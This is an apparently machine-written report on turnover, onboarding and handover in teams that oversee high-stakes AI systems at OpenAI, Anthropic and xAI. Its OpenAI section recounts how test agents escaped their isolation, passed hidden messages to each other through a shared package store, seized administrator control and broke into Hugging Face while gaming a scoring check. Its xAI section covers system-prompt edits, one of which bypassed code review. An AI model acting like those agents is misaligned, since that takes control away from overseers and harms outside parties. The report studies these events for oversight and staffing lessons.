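# Staffing, onboarding and handover in teams that run high-stakes AI systems during rapid growth

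## What these teams do, and how fast growth changes who is in them

A high-stakes AI system is one whose failure or misuse can cause deaths, large losses or harm to many people, such as a self-driving taxi or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. How well people build, test and monitor these systems, and step in when something goes wrong, depends on what they know. Fast growth puts that knowledge at risk. Experienced members leave or move to other work, new ones arrive faster than anyone can teach them, and people hand over tasks without passing on all the relevant facts. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have dealt with the same problem for decades. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have faced it within a few years because some have doubled or tripled their staff in a single year.

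### The work

This report is about the minority of an AI company's employees who test, release and run its systems. Evaluators test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and someone then uses their results to decide whether to release it. Other staff change a model's instructions and settings once it is in use. Much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation, and an employee with the right access can change it for every user at once. Monitoring staff look for signs of misuse or malfunction, and incident responders decide whether to undo a change, cut off a customer or shut down a feature. Companies that run driverless vehicles also employ remote assistance staff, who advise a vehicle on problems such as how to get past a lorry blocking the lane, while the vehicle still drives itself.

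AI now does part of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in the papers for its planned share offering that it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, review code and automate evaluations and safety audits (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, November 2026). Its engineers spend more of their time directing the work and checking the results. Each person's judgment therefore matters more, because one reviewer is now responsible for far more work than before.

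### Terms

Imagine ten people who take turns, day and night, watching a chatbot for misuse.

*Turnover* is the share of a team's members who leave it in a year, whether they quit, lose their jobs or move to other work. If one member of a ten-person team joins a rival and another transfers to a product team, the team's turnover is 20%, although the company has lost only one employee.

*Onboarding* is everything that happens between hiring a person and letting them do the job unsupervised. A new monitor might read old cases for a few weeks and then spend a month proposing account suspensions that a colleague has to approve.

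*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that experienced staff use but nobody has written down. For example, one of the ten knows that a certain alarm goes off every Monday because a large customer runs its tests then, and that someone should make a phone call if it goes off on a Thursday.

In a *handover*, one person, shift or team passes responsibility to another, along with the knowledge needed to carry it out. For example, a night monitor ending her shift tells her replacement that she has switched off a faulty filter and that he must make sure the engineers switch it back on.

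A *qualification* is a recorded judgment, based on a test, that a person may perform a given task. It can expire, and a manager can withdraw it. For example, a monitor who has passed a test on fifty past cases may suspend accounts on her own, but her qualification expires when a new model replaces the old one, and she has to take the test again.

*Minimum staffing* is the smallest number of qualified people who must be present before anyone may operate the system. If the rule for the chatbot is two and one falls ill, the company finds a substitute or takes the service offline. The rule is hardest to keep during *surge demand*, a sudden rise in work that needs human attention, beyond what normal staffing can handle. For example, a trick for getting past the chatbot's safeguards might spread on social media and set off fifty alarms in an hour at a desk that normally gets five.

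### The tenure arithmetic

A team's *tenure mix* is the proportions of its members who have been on it for a short, medium or long time. Two numbers are enough to calculate the share of newcomers.

Suppose a company starts the year with N people. A share *a* of them leaves, so (1 − *a*)N of the original staff are still there at the end. Meanwhile headcount grows by a fraction *g*, to (1 + *g*)N. Everyone at year end who is not one of the original staff has joined during the year, so:

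share with under a year's service = 1 − (1 − *a*)/(1 + *g*)

The derivation assumes that no new hire leaves within the year, but in practice some do. If the company replaces them and still reaches the same headcount, the share stays the same, but more people go through onboarding.

In March 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, according to Tetley (2026) in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, as The Indian Express noted in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

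Growth of 3,500 on a base of 4,500 gives *g* = 0.78. If nobody leaves, 44% of the year-end staff are new. If 15% of the original staff (675 people) leave, 3,825 remain, and the company must hire 4,175 to reach its target of 8,000. New staff then make up 52% of the total. At 30% turnover, they make up 61%.

For the people who teach newcomers, the ratio of newcomers to experienced staff matters more than the percentage. At 15% turnover, OpenAI would have about 1.1 newcomers for each experienced person, so each experienced person would have a beginner to look after on top of their own job. A company with the same turnover and no growth has roughly one newcomer for every six experienced people, who can share the work of answering the beginner's questions and checking what the beginner does.

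The plan would require OpenAI to hire about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times. That rate matches 3,500 hires spread over every calendar day from the report to the end of December, without replacing anyone who leaves. Replacing 15% turnover and hiring only on working days would raise it to about 20 per working day.

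The 4,500 count is from March, so the percentages above cover only about nine months. They leave out people who joined in January or February, who would also have less than a year's service in December. Including them would raise the percentages. However, a yearly turnover of 15% is only about 11% over nine months, which lowers the 52% to 50%. Neither correction changes the result much.

Anthropic has already gone through faster growth than OpenAI was reported to be planning. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took the numbers from the company's registration statement with the US securities regulator. Over the last twelve months of that period headcount rose by about 170%. The same formula gives these results for the two companies:

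| Assumed turnover | OpenAI's reported plan: share new | Newcomers per experienced person | Anthropic, year to September 2026: share new | Newcomers per experienced person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0.8 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 52% | 1.1 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 61% | 1.5 | 74% | 2.9 |

At these growth rates, the share of newcomers on staff depends mostly on hiring. Good retention lowers that share, but even if nobody had left Anthropic, well over half of its staff would have been there for less than a year.

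By the same reasoning, at most 18% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 were there at the end of 2024, when it had 940 people. The Information reported that Anthropic started 2023 with 85 employees and that OpenAI had 375 that February. Employees from that time therefore make up less than 2% of Anthropic's present staff and no more than about 8% of a 4,500-person OpenAI.

### How many people there are, and how many leave

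Anthropic's count of 5,300 is the more reliable of the two current headcounts, because it comes from a filing for which the company is legally responsible. For OpenAI, an organisation chart on The Information's website (Palazzolo, 2026, *OpenAI*) gave roughly 4,500 employees as of July 16, 2026, the same number as in March. That figure may have been out of date, since a company trying to add a dozen people a day rarely stops growing for four months, but it is also possible that hiring had stalled. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles headcounts from company statements and press reports, warns that nobody measures them consistently. Companies differ, for example, in what they outsource.

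Turnover is harder to establish. The public figures come from outside firms that track the careers of large numbers of people, and they differ noticeably from one firm to another.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own database of careers, published the retention figures that the press has quoted most. Among people hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% of those who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a steady rate, 67% retention after two years means that about 18% leave each year, and 80% means about 11%. These people joined when the companies were a small fraction of their present size. SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff,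 but those figures are for large technology firms such as Alphabet and Apple, and the report gave no such rate for the AI companies as a group.

Zeki Data, a British data company, counted hires per departure. It used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The ratios SignalFire published in August 2025 were much lower for Anthropic and OpenAI. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* gave them as 2.68 for engineers at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI.

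Algebra helps to choose between them. If a company hires *r* people for each one who leaves, it gains *r* − 1 people per departure, so if its staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year, the leavers are *g*/(*r* − 1) of the starting staff. Zeki also estimated that research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. With Zeki's own ratios, that implies yearly turnover of about 21% at OpenAI and 7% at Anthropic, roughly what the two-year retention figures suggest. With SignalFire's ratio, Anthropic would have lost some 90% of its starting staff in a year, which SignalFire's own 80% retention figure rules out. The calculation is rough, since it mixes average growth over several years with ratios from one. Still, SignalFire's ratios probably measure something other than what they appear to, and the 15% row of the table is a reasonable middle guess for both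 companies, with 30% as a pessimistic case.

### What the share of newcomers leaves out

All of this concerns whole companies, and any one team can differ greatly from its company's average. Sales, finance and recruitment have been growing faster than technical work at Anthropic, where the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56% in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 sales and related jobs made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, against 12% and 7% for research. An evaluation team might therefore be more settled than its company, but it might also be much less settled. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that several safety employees had resigned from major AI companies in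 the months before September 2026, and two resignations would remove a third of a six-person team.

Company-wide figures also don't show transfers. The paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors. By August 2026, 13 of them had left the company, and Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects within a year. A count of resignations would miss people who changed projects but stayed at the company, though their former colleagues can still contact them.

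Percentages can also mislead in the opposite direction. DeepMind gained specialists in language models and related systems over twelve months, although Nolan describes Zeki's figures as a net loss. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But about two people joined for each one who left, so about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left, though their share of the staff may have shrunk.

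Many newcomers are experts. The Pragmatic Engineer found that the leading AI companies recruit largely from Google, Meta, Microsoft and similar firms. Beginners have become rare. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. An engineer who has run large systems for ten years needs far less teaching than a graduate, but she still has to learn what is specific to the team, such as why its previous members set a safety filter's threshold where it is, or whom to call at night. Her experience elsewhere can make her confident enough not to ask.

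Long service doesn't guarantee that someone can do the job either. Rai reported that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so someone who joined in 2023 learned a job that has since changed almost completely. Tenure only measures exposure to the work, so a team has to test people to learn whether they can do the task, which is the purpose of a qualification.

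AI may also change how newcomers learn, though it is unclear whether for better or worse. A study by Anthropic of its own employees found that they now took questions to Claude first that they used to ask colleagues. This takes some load off experienced staff, and it probably works well when the answer is written down. Tacit knowledge is not written down, and some employees reported fewer chances for mentoring because of the change. Senior staff are also supervising AI agents as well as newcomers. By August 2026 the agents at Anthropic were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. One engineer, quoted by NDTV, told the company's researchers about facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The table's ratio of 2.2 newcomers per experienced person therefore understates the demands on experienced staff.

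### Three routes to lost competence

Growth and turnover can damage a team's competence in different ways, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Teams sometimes lose knowledge when people leave. Suppose the only monitor who can tell the Monday alarm from the Thursday alarm takes a job elsewhere. Nothing breaks that day, but months later the alarm goes off on a Thursday and the team ignores it, because nobody still there knows that the two alarms differ. This kind of loss depends on *a* in the formula, and above all on which people leave. A company can slow it by persuading people to stay, or by getting them to write down what they know and train a successor before they go.

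Sometimes newcomers act before they are ready. For example, a new engineer might get permission to edit the system prompt in his first week and change a line without knowing how strongly the model reacts to that kind of wording. A colleague two desks away could have warned him, so the team still had the knowledge he lacked. *g* matters most for this kind of mistake because it determines how many people are still learning and how many can check on them. The obvious safeguards are to withhold access until a person has qualified and to require a second approval until then.

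Information can also fail to pass between competent people. For example, a night monitor forgets to tell her replacement that she switched off a filter. He is as well trained as she is and would have dealt with it at once had he known. This can happen without turnover or growth, since a desk with three shifts a day has 1,095 handovers a year even if the same people work there for a decade. More training would not help these two. They need a fixed handover routine, with a written log that they go through together before she leaves.

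Real failures often involve more than one of these routes. For example, an experienced evaluator resigns at short notice, a recent hire takes over her tests, and they have one afternoon for the handover. After an incident, it therefore helps to ask separately whether anyone still on the team knew the relevant fact, whether the person who acted had the skill to use it, and whether those two people ever spoke.

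## OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and July 2026 OpenAI closed three of its safety teams and twice reorganised the rest. The Financial Times reported a fourth closure, which OpenAI denies. Most of the work continued under other people, so much depended on what they learned from their predecessors.

| Team | Duty | Last leader | What changed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
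| Superalignment | Research on making AI that is smarter than people safe | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Closed, May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed, October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | Closed by February 2026 | Its seven staff moved to other teams |
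| Safety Systems | Model behaviour, safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities | Johannes Heidecke | New reporting line and interim head, July 2026 | Saachi Jain, under a vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Dylan Scandinaro | Lost its head, July 2026; closure reported and denied | A leader for each risk, all reporting to Jain |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

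### Who left and who took over

OpenAI closed Superalignment in the same week that its two leaders resigned. The company described this as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. He was the third leader of OpenAI's alignment research to leave in three months.

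The rank and file were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. That would be 47% turnover in under eight months, more than twice the yearly rate for OpenAI as a whole. The headcounts are one former employee's estimates, and people could disagree about who counted as working on AGI safety.

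Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that part of his team's work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. It is therefore unclear who took over the team's main question, which was whether OpenAI was ready for what it was building.

Preparedness has changed heads more often than any other team. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI set it up under a December 2023 framework, along with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that reviews safeguards. Aleksander Mądry led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and stepped down around March 2025 to become, as he put it, an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several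 teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over all governance. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

About ten months passed before OpenAI announced another head of Preparedness. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the post for less than six months, and none of the three heads stayed a full year.

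Also in February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the team Achiam had led since September 2024 and that he would become "chief futurist". He resigned in early July, a few days before news of Heidecke's exit, according to Gizmodo. Agarwal also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

WIRED first reported that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke had been at OpenAI since 2021 and that his work included the preparedness evaluations. His interim successor, Saachi Jain, had led safety teams at the company, so she already knew the organisation.

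People inside OpenAI disagree about what these changes mean. One source told Axios that the summer's executive departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its subject areas among senior staff in existing teams. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

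Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) is a corrected version of an earlier story and includes an apology. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial above her original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks. Neither disputes that Scandinaro is no longer head, and he now works on the implications of self-improving AI. Engadget understood his exit as head to be the only change to the team but did not name its source. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

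The disagreement is about whether the people who assess these risks still form one team. A membership list or a shared budget would help settle it, but OpenAI mentioned neither in its statement. Part of the reported change may also have happened earlier, since OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that the work was already spread across several teams.

The quality of the work depends more on who looks at all the risks together. Constantin wrote that no single team was now doing this. OpenAI says Jain does, but she is also responsible for the rest of safety, whereas Scandinaro was hired to concentrate on catastrophic risks.

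Testing continued after the reported closure. About a week later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. The break-in happened more than two weeks before the reported reorganisation of Preparedness, so the reorganisation cannot have caused it. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs as early as May, but what they knew did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

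The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent, a running copy of a model, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a store of software packages that all of them could reach. They left each other messages in it and tricked it into fetching things from the internet.

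An internal team saw an agent doing both in late May, during training. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the holes they had found. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had a new route to the internet and a new message board.

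At least two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board before July 5, and apparently neither had conveyed its significance to the people in charge that day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This was a failure to pass on information, and OpenAI's account of the escalation does not mention inexperience or short staffing. The earlier departures might have made such a failure more likely, but nobody has shown that they did.

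METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents behaved. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had enough people watching the agents or had trained those people properly. It does give an idea of how much there was to watch, since about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

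Software that OpenAI already had might have helped more than extra staff. The company used automatic monitors to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had already improved them using what it learned from the incident, which made the test easier to pass.

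### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation.

In a statement on October 9, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They wrote that the company had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. They also wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

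Korbak said managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

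An outsider can't say who is right without knowing what the three shared, and with whom, but the sides agree about what should happen next. The letter asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and let its researchers talk freely with others in the field. A research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed". The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI is sincere.

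Dismissals like these leave almost no room for a handover. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. A company that suspects someone of mishandling secrets has an obvious reason to do this, but OpenAI lost whatever Korbak knew about METR's unanswered questions and had not written down. The May warning about the message board needed someone to pass it upwards, and the remaining staff may be less likely to do that if they think three colleagues lost their jobs for talking about safety.

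Anthropic has lost senior safety people too. Schulman stayed there for about six months before joining a start-up, Thinking Machines, in February 2025. A year later Scandinaro left for OpenAI, and in the same month Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse the company of any specific breach. Three cases are weak evidence about turnover, and Anthropic has the better company-wide retention figures. These were also individual departures, whereas OpenAI closed Leike's and Brundage's teams when they left, so successors with questions first had to find out where the former team members had gone.

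### Handing over an evaluation function

If the person who runs OpenAI's tests for hacking ability moves to another job, the colleague who takes over will find the test software and old scores on the company's servers, but will need more than these to do the job.

The new evaluator first has to know the thresholds, the results that oblige the company to act. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. When OpenAI introduced that version, it explained that a model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In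 August it announced a rewrite because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

To apply a written threshold to a particular model, an evaluator needs to know the reasons behind it and how strong the evidence must be. In August OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities. An evaluator who thought the company had to prove them first would not have acted on the same results. OpenAI explains some of these judgments in its system cards, the safety reports that it publishes with major models. In the card for ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, it said that it was treating the model as High for biological risk as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. But each card covers only the decision OpenAI made about one model, so a successor can't learn from it which other arguments the company came close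 to accepting.

Someone who inherits the job also needs to know whether past exceptions were mistakes or precedents. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and when TechCrunch asked why, it said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the safety report. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change. For other exceptions, a newcomer has to rely on internal records and colleagues, which may not be much help. "I could never really tell what we had promised," one former employee told Obsolete.

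The test tools have faults that don't show up in a score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these were impossible because the weakness they targeted could not be exploited. An evaluator who didn't know this would think a score of 78% was mediocre when it might be close to the maximum. The fault was also dangerous, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198. OpenAI reported the pattern only after its investigation, although a running list of tasks that no model had solved would have revealed it earlier.

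The published description of ExploitGym would also have misled a newcomer. In that description, the scorer checks whether a model found the answer by the intended method, but OpenAI's own version did not. The agents had read the public documents too, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to fool a check that did not exist. System cards warn that test scores are only a lower bound on what a model can do, but that warning does not replace a list of each test's quirks.

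Open concerns are the easiest to lose because they have not yet led to a decision that someone would record. The message board was an open concern between late May and July. A useful handover note would have included who had seen it, when, what they feared and what would settle the matter. The framework sets out how OpenAI assesses a model, and a system card describes the risks OpenAI is willing to discuss in public, but neither is meant to list open concerns.

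Finally, the successor must know who can delay a release. Formally, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, so the evaluator can argue for a delay but not impose one. The evaluator's influence may not survive a change of staff, even though this formal power does. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor got the title, but Mądry could not hand over the trust he had built up with the leadership.

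The rules for stopping a test were vaguer. On June 27, on-call staff had to judge whether the run could continue. Since the incident, OpenAI has begun to write down who may stop a run and who must approve its restart. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A newcomer on a night shift no longer needs the confidence to overrule a research team, because doubt alone is enough reason to stop.

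### One central team or safety staff everywhere

OpenAI's case for spreading safety work through its development teams is mostly about speed. In his July memo, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had "come down greatly". A separate team that gets a finished model shortly before release has little time to fix the problems it finds, whereas people who work alongside the developers can change the training while it is still going on. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument to some extent. OpenAI traced the incident partly to habits the main model had picked up in training. That model was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release, so a team that only checked models before release would never have seen it.

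Critics reply that safety staff will find it harder to say no if their boss is also responsible for getting the model finished. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. Public evidence so far suggests that she has used that position to stop work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that, after the break-in, she said training runs would have to meet the new safety requirements and teams could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". A separate head of safety would have had to ask the research side to stop. But this was just after a public embarrassment, when stopping was easy to justify. It will be harder to stop when a rival is about to release something and there is little evidence of danger.

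A central team can apply the same standard to every model and connect signs that look harmless on their own. For example, one group may notice agents leaving notes for each other while another notices odd network traffic. A central team also gives a worried employee an obvious place to raise concerns.

However, OpenAI had a Preparedness team with a head throughout May and June 2026, and the warnings still did not reach the right people. A central team only hears what the development teams tell it. It can also depend too much on one person, and Preparedness had three heads in under three years, with a gap of about ten months between two of them.

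OpenAI says it now combines a specialist for each risk with one head of safety above them. That could work, and no single resignation would remove all the expertise. But it needs a shared record of open concerns and someone with the time to read it. OpenAI's plan after the incident is to specify which teams must join a response and who decides. That would fix the fault the incident exposed, whether or not Preparedness counts as a team.

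### Whether the evaluations got worse

Some signs suggest that OpenAI's evaluations became shorter or narrower, but no public evidence shows that they got worse because people left. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. OpenAI answered that its practices were still "really rigorous". That same month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new framework dropped an earlier promise to test versions of models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

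Both changes came after the closures of 2024, so the departures could have contributed, but competition would explain the changes just as well. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse if software now does in an hour what used to take a person a week.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI has become more cautious. The August 2026 tests led it to pause work on Astra, although the pause hurt the company. It now also requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. These steps don't prove that the tests are any better at finding dangerous abilities.

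A fair comparison would give the current evaluators a model that their predecessors had tested, hide the old results and see whether they found the same abilities. Another would count the dangerous abilities that OpenAI missed and outsiders found after each release. Without such a comparison, the best-documented error is the one Pachocki admitted, that OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI made this error before the reported break-up of Preparedness, while Scandinaro was still in charge.

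## xAI's Grok: a new hire's change and a very small safety team

In 2025, one person at xAI could apparently change what its chatbot, Grok, told everybody, and the company blamed the first such change on a recent hire. This was a more basic weakness than the one at OpenAI, where warnings did not reach the right people before the Hugging Face break-in. Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk founded xAI in 2023, merged it with X in March 2025 and made it part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026.

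### How one edit reaches everyone

Every conversation with Grok starts from the same stored system prompt, so an edit takes effect with the next question from any user. Nobody has to retrain the model, and users don't have to install anything.

Changing a model through training takes much longer than editing its prompt, which leaves time for tests. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who described a prompt edit as the way to change a chatbot's answers very fast without regard to side effects. These can be large because the model gets the instruction with every question, including unrelated ones. A bad edit is also quick to undo, but only once somebody notices it.

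### The new hire's edit

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, confirmed the line was real. He wrote that a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

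That is the company's version, and xAI did not name the employee. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. If so, xAI had a review process, and the reviewers made a mistake as well as the new hire.

The newcomer may also have understood the culture quite well. Days before users found the line, Grok had said that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty, and xAI had responded by adding an instruction to the prompt. A new hire who saw this could easily have concluded that quickly adding a line to the prompt was the normal way to fix embarrassing answers about Musk. In April, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Trump and Musk as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. Grok gave the same new answer however the question was worded, which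 suggested that xAI had made the change on purpose.

Better onboarding might still have prevented the February edit. A new engineer with some training and supervised practice knows whom to ask. But Babuschkin's explanation doesn't cover why the software accepted a change nobody else had approved. If asking for confirmation is only a custom, the company depends on everyone with access remembering to ask every time.

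Some invented numbers show how much this matters in a growing company. Suppose 50 employees can publish a prompt change, and each has a 2% chance of publishing a harmful one in a given year. The chance of at least one harmful edit that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Training that halves everyone's error rate lowers it to 39%. Requiring a second approval that catches nine in ten harmful edits lowers it to about 10%, even without better training. If the company grows until 150 people have access, the chance is 95% without the second approval and 26% with it. The calculation assumes that the reviewer reads each change carefully and that nobody can bypass the review, but somebody at xAI did bypass it in May 2025.

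### The May edit and three promises

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours, Grok responded to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of racially motivated killing. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the claim and of an anti-apartheid song.

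xAI stated the next day that the edit was unauthorised, that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented the company's code review. It did not say who. Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shares claims of this kind, which led to speculation, but no public evidence shows who made the edit or how long that person had worked there. Poor onboarding is a weak explanation in any case. A person who gets around a review at three in the morning probably knows that the review exists.

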